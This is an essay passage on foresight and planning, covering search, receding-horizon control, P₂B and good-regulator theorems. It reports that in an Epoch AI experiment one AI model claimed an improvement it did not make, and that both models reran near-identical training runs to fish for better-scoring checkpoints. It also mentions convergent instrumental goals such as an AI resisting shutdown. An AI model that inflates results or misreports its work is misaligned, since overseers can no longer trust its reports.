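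On the thief's silent lock, searching for novelty would mean never trying the same setting twice, which he was already doing. Novelty search works better in a maze because many different networks finish in the same few places, and a small change to a network that can reach one place often lets it reach the next.

Novelty search doesn't use the target to choose the next attempt, but it still needs a way to check whether a robot has reached the goal, because otherwise it would keep searching after finding the solution. Lehman and Stanley say this, and warn against concluding that novelty search is simply better. They suggest using it to find a rough solution and then the objective to refine it. Another remedy is to reward a series of easier goals along the way, but whoever designs the series needs to know something about the route.

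### Errors that nobody can undo

In a passage that Elster quotes, the philosopher Leibniz compares human appetites to a falling stone. The stone takes the straightest path towards the centre of the earth, but it can't foresee the rocks it will break on. It would have got closer if it had had the intelligence and the means to turn aside. A search that runs thousands of trials loses only one when a robot gets stuck in a dead end, whereas the stone can't try again after it breaks.

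Suppose each wrong setting has a 1 per cent chance of jamming the lock for good. The thief with the silent lock now opens it only about one time in ten. With the helpful display, he tries at most ten wrong settings before the right one, so he succeeds at least nine times in ten.

If every wrong setting jams the lock, the display is useless, because the thief sees its first reading only after he has set the switches. He has one chance in 1,024 of opening the lock. Only someone who already understands the mechanism can still be confident of opening it.

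That person needs information in advance, but not necessarily foresight. If a locksmith gives the thief the combination, he can set the switches without predicting anything. The snake whose strike is over before it can be corrected may be in a similar position, because its ancestors went through the trials and fatal errors. Foresight is hardest to replace when a task is unfamiliar and also allows no mistakes, because nobody has a tested answer to pass on. Even then, foresight can be wrong, and a thief who misunderstands the mechanism will jam the lock just as a thief who guesses will.

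An irreversible step can also look like success. In Elster's example of waiting, moving from A to B is a real improvement, but it puts C, a better option, out of reach. A checker that compares B only with A will approve the move, however careful the comparison, because seeing the loss requires knowing about C.

### A measurable score and costly experiments

Much scientific research allows more than one attempt, but each attempt is expensive. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two AI models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, had to invent a new technique for the later stages of training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

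The target was clear, since the technique had to outscore a strong existing method. Epoch AI compared the results with those of self-distillation policy optimisation, a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. With this technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 15 per cent of the human technique's gain, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Without that adjustment, which was large, the figure is 35 per cent. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement, although the model reported one.

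Both models also repeatedly ran near-identical training runs, so a useless method could look good by chance. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten will typically be about 1.5 points above their average. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well.

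Missing foresight is a natural explanation. When a researcher can test only a few ideas, they have to predict which of the others would fail. AI does much better when it can test many ideas. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes an AI search that produced a small, heavily used piece of graphics-processor code that beat the best human version by more than 15 per cent. Expert engineers said its strategy resembled that of the best human versions but was better executed. Both tasks had a score, so the lack of a checker can't explain the difference. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says that agents now make progress where success is easy to verify, but a measurable score was not enough in Epoch AI's experiment.

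The follow-up tests count against this explanation, at least as a complete one. Newer models had probably seen the human paper during training, so they didn't need to discover the idea, but they still fell short. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the known technique. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that both having ideas and carrying them out are bottlenecks.

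Fable 5.1 began to implement the human technique but gave up after several negative experiments. This looks like the thief undoing a correct switch, because the model abandoned a route known to work when the early results were bad. But its implementation may have contained a mistake, in which case the bad results were accurate and the model lacked the skill to find the fault.

The comparison also puts the models at a disadvantage, because it sets them against a technique that people published after it had worked and leaves out the researchers who spent similar sums on ideas that failed. It covers only one technique, so the models might have compared better with another.

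The models may therefore have lacked foresight, good ideas, practical skill or some of each, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Epoch AI could find out more by asking both models and human researchers to forecast the result of each training run before it starts. If the models forecast as well as the people and still invented nothing useful, a lack of foresight would not explain their failure.

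## Must a planner know the whole route before it sets out?

A driver who can turn left, turn right or go straight at every junction has 531,441 possible routes through twelve junctions and about 200 trillion through thirty. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that *K* options at each of *N* steps make K^N sequences. Nobody can compare that many, so in all but the simplest tasks a planner has to set out before working out the best route.

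### Looking two blocks ahead

Suppose a planner must drive to an airport ten blocks due east on a square grid of streets, and roadworks have closed the fifth junction on the direct street. The shortest open route is twelve blocks, because it goes one block off the direct street and one block back to it. The planner can see only two blocks ahead. At each junction, it considers all the other junctions it could reach within two blocks and picks the one closest to the airport in a straight line. It drives one block towards that junction, then chooses again.

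The planner goes east for four blocks and reaches the roadworks, 6 blocks from the airport in a straight line. The best junction it can reach is one block north and one block east, about 5.1 blocks from the airport. The junction one block south and one block east is just as close, so it could pick either. It goes north, then east along the parallel street, and comes back south near the end. It arrives after twelve blocks, the fewest possible, although it never looked more than two blocks ahead and its first estimate was two blocks too low.

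Now suppose the planner uses an old map, which shows a tunnel from the third junction to the airport. The tunnel has closed, but the planner still scores that junction as one block from the airport. It drives there, finds no tunnel and moves on to the fourth junction, the best of the others. From there, the third junction again has the best score within reach, 1 against 5.1, so the planner turns back and keeps going between the two forever. Only the estimate has changed from the earlier example, with the same streets, target and look-ahead.

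Looking eight blocks ahead would break the loop, because from the fourth junction the planner would then find the airport, which has a score of 0. So a longer look-ahead can make up for a worse estimate, and vice versa. *The Effect of the Terminal Penalty in Receding Horizon Control* (Kunisch and Pfeiffer, 2018) studies this trade-off for problems in which a controller must bring a system to a steady state. If the score at the end of the look-ahead exactly equals the cost still to come, the controller acts optimally. If the score is only approximate, the error shrinks exponentially as the controller looks further ahead.

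### Learning from a wasted trip

The planner could also escape by remembering where it has been. In *Real-Time Heuristic Search* (1988), the computer scientist Richard Korf described a method that looks a fixed number of moves ahead, makes one move and then revises its estimate for the position it has just left. The new estimate is the estimated length of the second-best route from that position. In the city, the figure for the third junction would rise from 1 to about 8. At the fourth junction, going round the roadworks would then look better than going back.

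Korf proved that this method always reaches the goal, however bad the first estimates are, provided they are finite. The planner can't go round a loop for ever, because each time it leaves a position, it records a higher value there than the value of the position it moves to. Every lap therefore raises the lowest value on the loop, until some exit looks better than another lap. The proof assumes that there are finitely many positions, that every move has a positive length and that the goal can be reached from everywhere. Otherwise, a one-way street into a dead end can trap the planner, and in an infinite city bad estimates can send it the wrong way for ever.

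Korf tried the method on sliding-tile puzzles, in which the player moves one tile at a time into the only gap in a square frame. The estimate was just the sum of each tile's distance from its proper place.

| Puzzle | Moves looked ahead | Positions examined per move | Average moves taken | Average fewest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 tiles | 10 | 92 | 42 | 21 |
| 15 tiles | 22 | 2,622 | 106 | 53 |
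| 24 tiles | 25 | 4,057 | about 400 | about 100 (estimated) |

Setting out before it knew the whole route made the planner's solutions two to four times as long as necessary. Extra moves do no harm in a puzzle, and these were the first reported solutions of the 24-tile version by this kind of search.

### When the first step is a trap

Looking ahead matters most when a step looks good but leads somewhere bad. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer questions by following links through a database of facts, for example from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace. Some links were traps that looked best at the time but led away from the answer.

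Models that chose the best-looking link at each step fell into a trap on the first step 55.6 per cent of the time and recovered from only 5.4 per cent of first mistakes. Following several promising paths at once, while still judging each link by how it looked, raised the trap rate to 71.9 per cent. A short look-ahead cut the rate to 23.6 per cent. Wang and colleagues' method, FLARE, simulates paths three steps ahead, uses the results to rescore the first step, and plans again after each move. It fell into 17.8 per cent of the traps and recovered from 29.7 per cent of first mistakes.

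Wang and colleagues also proved that choosing by immediate appearance can be arbitrarily bad, and that a single step of look-ahead is optimal in some environments. The first proof uses a choice where the option that looks better leads to nothing and the other leads to a large reward. The same construction defeats any fixed look-ahead if the reward is one step beyond it and the estimate doesn't reflect that reward, so no fixed depth is reliable in every environment.

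The broader conclusion, that reasoning is not planning, depends on treating a language model's reasoning as a series of choices, each based only on the next step. This fairly describes the models in the test that picked one link at a time, but it fits less well when a model writes out several possible continuations and compares them before acting.

### Making a new plan after every step

The planner in the city used only the first block of each plan. Engineers call this *receding-horizon control*, or model predictive control. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that plans a fixed number of steps, carries out the first, measures the result and plans again.

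Suppose a boat has to reach an island 20 hours away, and a current the navigator doesn't know about pushes it sideways by one kilometre an hour. If the navigator keeps to the original heading, the boat ends up 20 kilometres to one side. If the navigator re-aims at the island every hour, the boat misses by only about one kilometre, the last hour's drift, even though the navigator's model is just as wrong. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, gives a similar explanation for why replanning often works with inaccurate models, which is that each new plan can use what the controller learned from the last step.

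Many machines combine this with plain feedback. In an example from Gammelli and colleagues, a drone plans its path about ten times a second, and a feedback controller corrects its course about 200 times a second to keep it on that path. The feedback controller can correct for gusts of wind without information about the drone's destination, so the planner doesn't have to handle them.

Planning afresh after each action seems to help language models too. In a text-based simulation of household tasks, Wang and colleagues found that an agent that searched ahead and then committed to a whole plan succeeded 73.5 per cent of the time, while an agent using FLARE, which commits to one action at a time, succeeded 77.8 per cent. Other differences between the methods may explain some of the gap. A model trained on the task reached 77.4 per cent with only partial look-ahead, so good training made up for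 most of the planning it didn't do.

People also limit how much they plan. In one experiment that Kuperwajs and colleagues review, participants traced the most rewarding path through a lattice of discs as it scrolled down a screen. They preferred to look less far ahead, or to replan less often, rather than calculate less precisely. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2019) write in *Optimal planning to plan* that deciding how much to plan means weighing the effort of planning now against better choices later, and that people often plan only partially.

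Replanning can't repair a step that closes off the goal, such as a wrong setting that jams the thief's lock for good.

### Working backwards and choosing subgoals

A planner can also work backwards from its goal. If a gate closes at 18:00 and security takes 50 minutes, the traveller must be at the terminal by 17:10. The ring road takes half an hour, so the traveller must join it by 16:40, and the side streets take ten minutes, so they must leave home by 16:30. The traveller still relies on predictions, but only those that matter for catching the flight. This produces a list of subgoals, each with a deadline, and the traveller can set off without having worked out every turn between them.

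Subgoals can greatly reduce the work of planning. Suppose every sensible route through the twelve junctions crosses a particular bridge halfway. The driver can then plan each half separately, with 729 possibilities for each, or 1,458 in total instead of 531,441. A known landmark after every third junction reduces the total to 108. In some impressive demonstrations, people supply the landmarks.

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a robot arm that used a video-prediction model to plan just one step ahead. At each step, the system generated 800 candidate actions and refined them ten times, each time working from the ten best. For the task of moving an object to a new place, the researchers gave it three pictures to aim for in turn, showing the object in the gripper, the object near its destination and the final result. The arm aimed for the first picture for four steps, the second for ten and the last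 for four. Planning one step ahead was enough because people had already outlined the route and getting closer to the next picture was nearly always the right move.

*H-JEPA* (2026) describes a system that chooses its own subgoals. An upper level predicts in larger steps, and the first state in its plan becomes the subgoal for the level below. After ten steps in the environment, the system discards both plans and replans from its current state. The later part of the upper plan therefore serves only to help the system choose a sensible first subgoal.

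Kuperwajs and colleagues report that people similarly break long tasks into subtasks and drop branches that look unpromising, which saves effort but can make them miss a route that starts with a loss. In one theory, people look a few steps ahead and then rely on habit to judge how good the position they reach is. In a variant of noughts and crosses that requires four in a row, experts look further ahead than novices.

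### Search without listing the options

Most of these planners list possible moves and score them. John Wentworth, the researcher who described the bacteria around the grain of sugar, thinks this picture misleads people about how good planning works. He defines "general-purpose search" as any process that takes in a goal, from a broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. The definition doesn't specify how the process finds the plan, so it need not go through actions one by one. We can tell whether the search succeeded by evaluating the consequences of the finished plan.

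Wentworth's example is a trip to the grocery shop. Suppose a shopper has 14 possible time slots, five shops and six ways of getting to each, which makes 420 complete plans. The shopper checks the calendar and finds that only one slot is long enough, which rules out 390 plans without going through them one by one. The shopper then picks whichever shop is nearest at that time, and can work out the exact route and the space in the boot later.

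A good way to find such shortcuts is to ignore most of the constraints, solve the easier problem that remains, and use the answer as a guide while adding the constraints back. In a maze, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance to the exit. The driver's first estimate also ignored a constraint, the roadworks. Wentworth points out that these shortcuts depend heavily on the surroundings but much less on the goal. Straight-line distance helps with driving almost anywhere, so a planner that already uses it can take on a new destination at once. The planner can also set itself subgoals. Someone planning a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle might first use the same method to find a way to Sacramento.

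This is a convincing argument that planners don't need to list every possible action, but they still need to make predictions. The shopper has to know how long shopping takes and that frozen food melts. One such prediction can replace hundreds of separate comparisons. Wentworth treats gathering information, carrying out the plan and noticing when it needs changing as further skills, and he doesn't suggest that any search could solve every problem. Separately, he expects training to produce this kind of search in AI systems.

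### Passing the buck

Sometimes a planner can't even outline a route. For example, a programmer who has never built a web page but has to put a program online may plan only to find a suitable technology and then use it. The programmer can't work out the details of the second step until the first is finished.

*P₂B*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that nearly all good plans include steps that leave the planner better placed to reach its goal. The name is a recursive acronym for "Plan to P₂B Better". A planner that can't reach its goal by any obvious series of actions can "pass the buck", usually to its future self, and try to leave that self closer to the goal, able to close the remaining distance faster, or both. The essay's most ordinary example is a person who glances up from a phone while walking through a building. The glance doesn't bring them closer to the door, but it lets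 them see where the handle is.

Equipment works the same way. Someone who can dig one metre of trench a day needs ten days to dig ten metres. If they first spend three days fetching a digger that does five metres a day, the whole job takes five days. For a three-metre trench, fetching the digger would be slower, and the two methods take equally long at 3.75 metres. Getting better equipment first is worthwhile only when enough of the job remains.

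Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already observed that some subgoals, such as survival, keeping the same goal, better thinking and more resources, help with almost any final goal. AI safety researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals* and worry about them because a machine with a harmless goal might still resist being switched off. *P₂B* reduces the list to one maxim, "make there be more/better planners for the current goal". Survival keeps the planner in existence, and keeping the same goal stops its future self from planning for something else. Knowledge improves its predictions, and resources give it more options.

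The essay adds that a planner with a poor world model or too few options can plan to improve them. A planner that never did this would be stuck with those faults.

### Is P₂B true by definition?

A planner that always prepared and never acted would achieve nothing. In the essay, P₂B is therefore only the subgoal that suits nearly every goal, and a planner should take any obvious action that leads directly to its final goal. In the comments, one author went further, writing that for almost any goal the best approach is to concentrate mostly on P₂B and think only occasionally about the goal itself. That is too strong for short jobs, as the three-metre trench shows, but it becomes more plausible as the goal gets more distant.

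A more serious problem is that the claim may be nearly empty. The essay counts anything that behaves enough like a planner as one, including a collection of rules of thumb that never predicts a consequence, and it also defines "better" broadly. The essay raises this objection and replies "fair enough", but defends the idea as a useful way to think about agency. When a commenter complained that the essay hadn't named a problem the idea was meant to solve, a co-author apologised and said that the essay was the first part of an explanation of what agency is and why it is powerful. That is a reasonable excuse for a first instalment, but it doesn't show that the maxim rules anything out.

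Another commenter asked why resources should serve planning rather than the other way round, since better planning lets an agent use resources that it couldn't use before. Pointing out that carrying out plans achieves the goal doesn't settle this, because using resources achieves it too. The commenter conceded that this might be a quibble about which to call more fundamental. The essay's definition of "better" suggests an answer, because it includes being closer to the goal as well as planning more effectively. The digger counts as an improvement because it shortens the job, but then the digging explains the benefit without any reference to planning.

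The most telling objection came from a commenter who described a table that lists the best action for every possible situation. The commenter pointed out that such a table can't get better at planning, yet for many goals its actions would still include staying alive and gaining power. Another commenter replied that the table is a planner under the essay's definition because it acts like one, so it improves its planning when it gathers means for later use. This reply fits the essay, which allows rules of thumb "all the way down" if the behaviour is close enough.

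However, if a planner has to compare predicted consequences with a target, the table isn't a planner and the objection succeeds. Survival and resources are useful because they help a system reach its goal, whether or not it plans. Their usefulness doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue them, since that depends on how it chooses its actions.

A real planner has to recognise which actions will leave it better placed. The person digging the trench must predict that the digger will save time, but needn't know what lies under the soil. The programmer must expect some web technology to do the job, but needn't know which. A planner that can't predict this much has no reason to prefer one step to another and must use trial and error. With Korf's method it would still reach its goal eventually, but perhaps only after searching everywhere else.

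The prediction can also be wrong, as it was for the driver with the old map. One commenter on *P₂B* wrote that they read more textbooks when they don't know what to do next in their research. They can't say what will come of it, but they have to be right about which books will help.

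## Must a system that reliably reaches one goal contain information about its world?

A heating controller can hold a room at 20°C without a forecast, and a driver can reach an airport while looking only two blocks ahead. Both manage with little information about their surroundings, and since 1970 several people have tried to prove how little is enough. Their theorems use different definitions of success and information, and the most famous theorem is much weaker than the title of its paper suggests.

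### The Good Regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*, set out to show that anything that controls a system well must model it. They thought this would give neurology a theoretical basis, because a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to model its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports that their paper has more than 1,700 citations and that people still debate whether the paper shows what its title claims.

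In Conant and Ashby's setting, a system is in one of several states, a regulator responds, and the state and response together determine the outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure uncertainty about the outcome by its *entropy*, in bits. If 32 outcomes are equally likely, the entropy is five bits, because five yes-or-no questions are enough to identify which one occurred. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero.

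They proved that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action when the system is in the same state. Suppose a regulator heats a room on some cold days, making it warm, and leaves it cold on others. If the room is warm on most days of the year, always heating it on cold days would make the outcome more predictable, and if it is cold on most days, never heating it would. A regulator that is as successful as possible therefore can't vary its action for a given state in any way that changes the outcome. The simplest such regulator also lacks variation that doesn't affect the outcome, so it has one action for each state.

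Conant and Ashby call this rule a model because the regulator's actions are "merely the system's actions as seen through a mapping". This is a very weak sense of "model". A rule such as "heat when it's cold, run the fan when it's hot" doesn't contain enough information to predict what would happen if the heater ran on a hot day. If the walls are so thick that the room stays at 20°C whatever the weather, the best regulator does nothing. Doing nothing in every state also fits the definition, so even a block of wood in the room would count as a model of the weather.

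The proof also assumes that the regulator can respond to the system's exact state, so the "model" may be only a copy of a sensor reading. Conant and Ashby concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Thobani (2024) concludes in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that the theorem is no evidence that internal models are necessary, because its definition of a model also covers systems that don't use one.

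### Two repairs

John Wentworth proved a version in which the regulator does have to store information, because it receives the evidence before it receives its task.

Suppose the thief glimpses the correct setting of a lock with three switches and can write himself a note. Later, someone tells him which switch he must set, and he gets one try. If it will always be the first switch, he needs only one bit, to record whether that switch goes up or down. If it could be any of the three, he needs three bits, because any two settings of the lock differ on at least one switch, and that may be the one he has to set.

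In general, the regulator receives some evidence, keeps a memory of it, learns its task and then acts on the memory and the task alone. Wentworth showed that if the tasks are varied enough, the smallest memory that still allows the best possible action is equivalent to a list of how probable each state of the system is, given the evidence. "Varied enough" means that whenever two pieces of evidence lead to different probabilities, the best action differs in at least one task, so the memory must distinguish them. It doesn't need to distinguish evidence that leads to the same probabilities, because the same action is then best in every task.

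Researchers call the narrow memory an *information bottleneck*. The result depends on perfect play and on a memory that holds nothing superfluous, which are demanding conditions for a brain or a neural network. It is also strong only because the tasks vary. A thief who only ever sets the first switch can forget the other two, so the result requires a system with a single goal to store much less information.

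Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, instead claim that every good regulator has a model, but accept that the model may be trivial. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of the agent and its environment that the two never leave once they are in it. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with it in this set.

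A thermostat might keep a room between 19 and 25°C by switching the heating on below 20 and off above 24. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is between 19 and 24, and "off" as the belief that it is between 20 and 25. These beliefs are true as long as the thermostat works. Under this interpretation, a device that does the same thing whatever happens has only one belief, that the world is in a state where doing this works. Virgo and colleagues say that such beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, and that another observer might attribute different ones. Their theorem therefore covers many systems, but by itself it doesn't show that any of them contains much information about its world.

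### Does the heater have a model of the weather?

Conant and Ashby thought poorly of regulators that wait for an error before they act. In their example, a cow's brain makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. They say this response is only a reserve. When ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect it, and the temperature in the brain rises without falling first. A regulator that responds only to errors can't do this, because an error has to occur before it acts.

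The heater with an integral term is a regulator of this kind, but in steady weather it eventually removes the error completely. According to the *internal model principle*, which the control theorists Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s, a feedback controller can remove the error completely despite uncertainty about the system it controls only if it contains a model of the outside signal. A "model" here is a part that can generate the same kind of signal by itself.

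Once the room has settled at 20°C, the error is zero, but the controller still has to replace the heat that the room loses. Something inside it must therefore keep generating output without an error signal. The running total does this because it stays at its last value when the error is zero. It can match any constant loss, and nobody has to specify the size of the loss in advance. Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025), in *Regulation without calibration*, call integral control the clearest success of the theory and say that most industrial controllers exist to provide it.

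A controller needs more than this total to cancel a disturbance that keeps changing. If the temperature outside falls steadily by one degree an hour, the total has to keep growing, and it grows only while the room is too cold. The room therefore stays slightly below 20 degrees until an engineer adds a second total that sums the first. To cancel a regular swing between day and night, the controller needs an internal oscillation with a period of exactly 24 hours. An oscillation with a period of 23 hours would drift out of step, and the error would return.

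Sepulchre and colleagues consider this demand for an exact copy unrealistic in practice. They suggest that engineers could sometimes aim to control only particular events, such as the moments when a pendulum passes its lowest point, instead of its whole motion. A less exact copy might then be enough, although they say no theory of this exists yet.

So in the engineers' sense, the running total is a model of constant disturbances. It also carries information, since someone who knew how fast the room loses heat could use it to work out the temperature outside. But an open window could raise the total in the same way as a cold day, and the total doesn't distinguish them. The total alone also isn't enough to work out how warm the room would get if the heater ran at full power for an hour. It is useful, but it isn't a world model, because at most it amounts to an assumption that the present heat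 loss will continue.

The principle also has conditions that many successful controllers don't meet. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) lists them for a general version of the principle. The whole system must reach its target wherever it starts, and then stay there. Once it is on target, the controller must run without depending on what it senses. An ordinary thermostat fails the last condition because it has to keep reacting to the temperature to hold the room within its range. Any controller that corrects for noise and has some margin for error fails it too.

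The usual conclusion, that the controller models its environment, requires another condition. When the system is on target, each state of the environment must correspond to exactly one state of the whole system. Baltieri and colleagues find this condition hard to justify in practice. They also stress that the "model" is a correspondence between two systems, which a designer can describe from outside. It needn't be a mechanism inside the controller, let alone one the controller uses to try out actions.

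### One bit of control for one bit of information

In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, the physicist Hugo Touchette and the engineer Seth Lloyd worked out how much information a controller needs. They gave a new proof of their result in a longer paper. Their measure is the *mutual information* between the system's state and the controller's action, which is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other.

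The simplest example in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2004) amounts to a light that is equally likely to be on or off. The controller can flip the switch or leave it. If it can't detect whether the light is on, the light is still equally likely to end up on or off, whatever the controller does. If it can, it can ensure that the light ends up off, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, its reading carries about 0.53 bits, and the uncertainty falls by the same amount.

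A slightly larger game shows how the general theorem works. A computer picks one of the 32 strings of five binary digits at random, and a player enters a string of their own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to be as predictable as possible, and may see some of the computer's digits before choosing.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than enter a fixed string, such as 11111. It matches one time in 32, so 00000 comes up twice as often as it otherwise would and 11111 never comes up. This lowers the entropy from 5 bits to only 4.94. A player who sees some digits copies them and fills in the rest with ones.

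| Digits seen | Entropy of the output | Reduction in bits | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | none |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | none |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | none |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | none |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

The last column comes from Touchette and Lloyd's theorem:

reduction in entropy ≤ best blind reduction + mutual information between state and action.

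A "blind" controller's actions don't depend on the state. If a controller removes more uncertainty than the best blind controller could, its actions must carry at least as much information about the state as the difference between those two amounts.

The theorem uses the largest reduction that a blind controller could achieve from *any* starting distribution, so the best blind reduction for this game is one bit rather than 0.06. If the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, with equal chances, a player who always entered 11111 would always get 00000, which removes a whole bit. *Proof Explained* shows that no blind player can remove more. The last column therefore gives each reduction minus one bit.

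The proof shows why the blind term has to allow for every starting distribution. It groups the cases by the action the controller chooses, such as entering 10111. Within a group the controller always does the same thing, so it can remove no more uncertainty than the best blind controller starting from those cases. Its only other help comes from having sorted the cases into groups, and the mutual information measures how much uncertainty the sorting removes. But the cases in a group have their own distribution, which may be nothing like the original one, so a blind limit worked out for the original distribution may be too low for the group.

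Otherwise, the comparison can overstate how much information a player needs. In a harsher game, a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the other 31 strings at random, while a right guess still gives 00000. The computer picks between two starting strings with equal chances, so the starting entropy is one bit. A player who sees which one it picked needs one bit of information to bring the entropy down to zero. The best blind player guesses wrong half the time and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. Comparing the two players on this distribution alone would suggest that the sighted player needed about 3.5 bits. But from a known starting string, a blind player can keep the entropy at zero, so the correct blind term is zero and the theorem gives exactly one bit.

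The guarantee is often weak. A player who sees four digits uses four bits of information, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17 bits. Testing the same player on different inputs can strengthen the guarantee. *Proof Explained* points out that if the computer picks only strings ending in 1, this player always guesses correctly and removes four bits, which raises the guarantee to three bits.

For some targets, the guaranteed minimum of information is rightly zero. If every string led to 00000 whatever the player entered, a blind player would do as well as anyone. Earplugs similarly block noise without measuring it. But noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse, so their output has to carry information about the sound.

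Information about the state isn't enough either. A player who sees all five digits but enters the opposite of each never matches the computer's string and removes no uncertainty. The player also needs a rule that suits the game, and the theorem doesn't measure how much information about the game that rule contains.

The limit of one bit for one bit also doesn't apply to every kind of control. Suppose a terminal will send any message of up to a million bits, but only for someone who enters a 50-bit password. Guessing works about once in 10¹⁵ tries, so learning the password gives a person control over a million bits of output. An example like this one refuted Wentworth's conjecture that *n* bits of observation could add at most *n* bits of control in this sense.

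### A predictable outcome can be the wrong one

Touchette and Lloyd, like Conant and Ashby, rate a controller by how predictable it makes outcomes, whether or not anyone wants those outcomes. Suppose a city's streets fill with rubbish unless someone cleans them, and even hard work succeeds only on some days. A street cleaner who never works makes the state of the streets perfectly predictable, and so counts as an excellent regulator. One defence is that Conant and Ashby said they meant "good" in the sense of keeping things regular, but then their theorem is about regularity, and a system with a target needs more than that.

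A later theorem deals with this by comparing outcomes with a *goal distribution*, which specifies how often each outcome should occur. The gap between the two is zero when they match and grows as the wanted outcomes become less likely. If a policy matches the goal in all circumstances, its actions must carry at least as many bits about those circumstances as the smallest average gap that a blind policy can achieve. If it only comes close, this bound needs a correction term.

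Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone wants to go out with an umbrella if it is raining and without one if it isn't. Without any information about the weather, the best policy by this measure is to toss a coin, which succeeds half the time in either weather and leaves a gap of one bit. Someone who always gets it right must therefore have at least one bit of information about the weather, which is the amount needed to know whether it is raining.

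Touchette and Lloyd's theorem does not guarantee any information here. Staying at home every day also makes the outcome certain, though the outcome is failure, so the blind term is already as large as the reduction. The newer theorem can also handle targets that are meant to be unpredictable. For example, a poker player may want to bluff with a particular hand a third of the time, because always playing it the same way would work badly.

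### How much does an optimal policy reveal?

All of this concerns the present state of the world, but a policy can also contain information about how the world works. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) calculated how much of that information an observer can get from a policy that is optimal for a single goal.

Suppose a robot moves between two rooms, one of which has a charger, and gets a reward whenever it is in the charger room. Each room has a red button and a blue button, and each button has a fixed probability of taking the robot to the charger room, or keeping it there. An observer who knows nothing about these probabilities learns that the best policy is to press red in the first room and blue in the second. The observer can conclude that red is more likely than blue to lead to the charger room from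 the first room, and that the opposite is true in the second. These two comparisons give the observer two bits of information, but the observer still can't tell whether red works nine times in ten or one time in ten.

Harwood and colleagues proved that, for any number of states *n* and actions *m*, an optimal policy gives exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment. The goal can be any reward that depends on the state, as long as it isn't the same in every state. The robot can add up its rewards over a limited time, average them over an unlimited time, or give later rewards less weight.

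The proof pairs up possible worlds. If two policies differ only in the first room, where one presses red and the other blue, then every world in which the red policy is best has a twin in which those two buttons swap effects and the blue policy is best. Any two policies can be matched in this way, so each is best in an equal share of the possible worlds. Ties don't matter, because they require exact coincidences between the probabilities, and the share of worlds with such coincidences is zero. Each of the *n* states allows *m* actions, so there are *mⁿ* policies. Learning which one is best therefore narrows the possible worlds to one part in *mⁿ*, which is *n* log₂ *m* bits of information.

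An environment with 20 states and five actions has about 95 trillion possible policies, so knowing which one is optimal gives about 46 bits of information. Describing the environment itself takes 1,900 probabilities, or roughly 19,000 bits if each is recorded to about three decimal places. The optimal policy therefore provides very little of the information needed to describe the environment.

The exact figure depends on strong assumptions. Before seeing the policy, the observer must have no reason to expect one action to be better than another. Someone who already knows that doors marked "exit" usually lead outside would learn less from a policy that sends the robot through them. The robot must always detect exactly which state it is in, and its policy can't involve memory or chance.

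The policy must also be exactly optimal. A mistake in a room that the robot rarely enters may barely affect the robot's performance, but it still changes the policy. Harwood and colleagues leave open how much information a nearly optimal policy must contain, which is the question that matters for real animals and machines.

### Where the information comes from

A player who sees the computer's digits gets new information in every game, whereas the robot's policy already contains its information about the buttons before it moves. An engineer might have measured all the probabilities, calculated the best action for each room and given the robot only the resulting list. Trial and error could also produce the list without anyone predicting anything, much as selection produced agents that could find a hidden goal in a square arena. In both cases, the robot only has to check which room it is in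 and press the button listed for that room.

Such a list contains everything that Harwood and colleagues' theorem requires. For 20 states and five actions, it takes about 46 bits to write down and gives the same amount of information about the environment. That leaves no bits to describe where each button leads. The robot never compares what the buttons would do, so it can follow the best possible policy without foresight.

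An observer can obtain even the 46 bits only by knowing that the list is optimal and which reward it is optimal for. The robot can reach the charger without this information.

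## Does pursuing many different goals require a world model?

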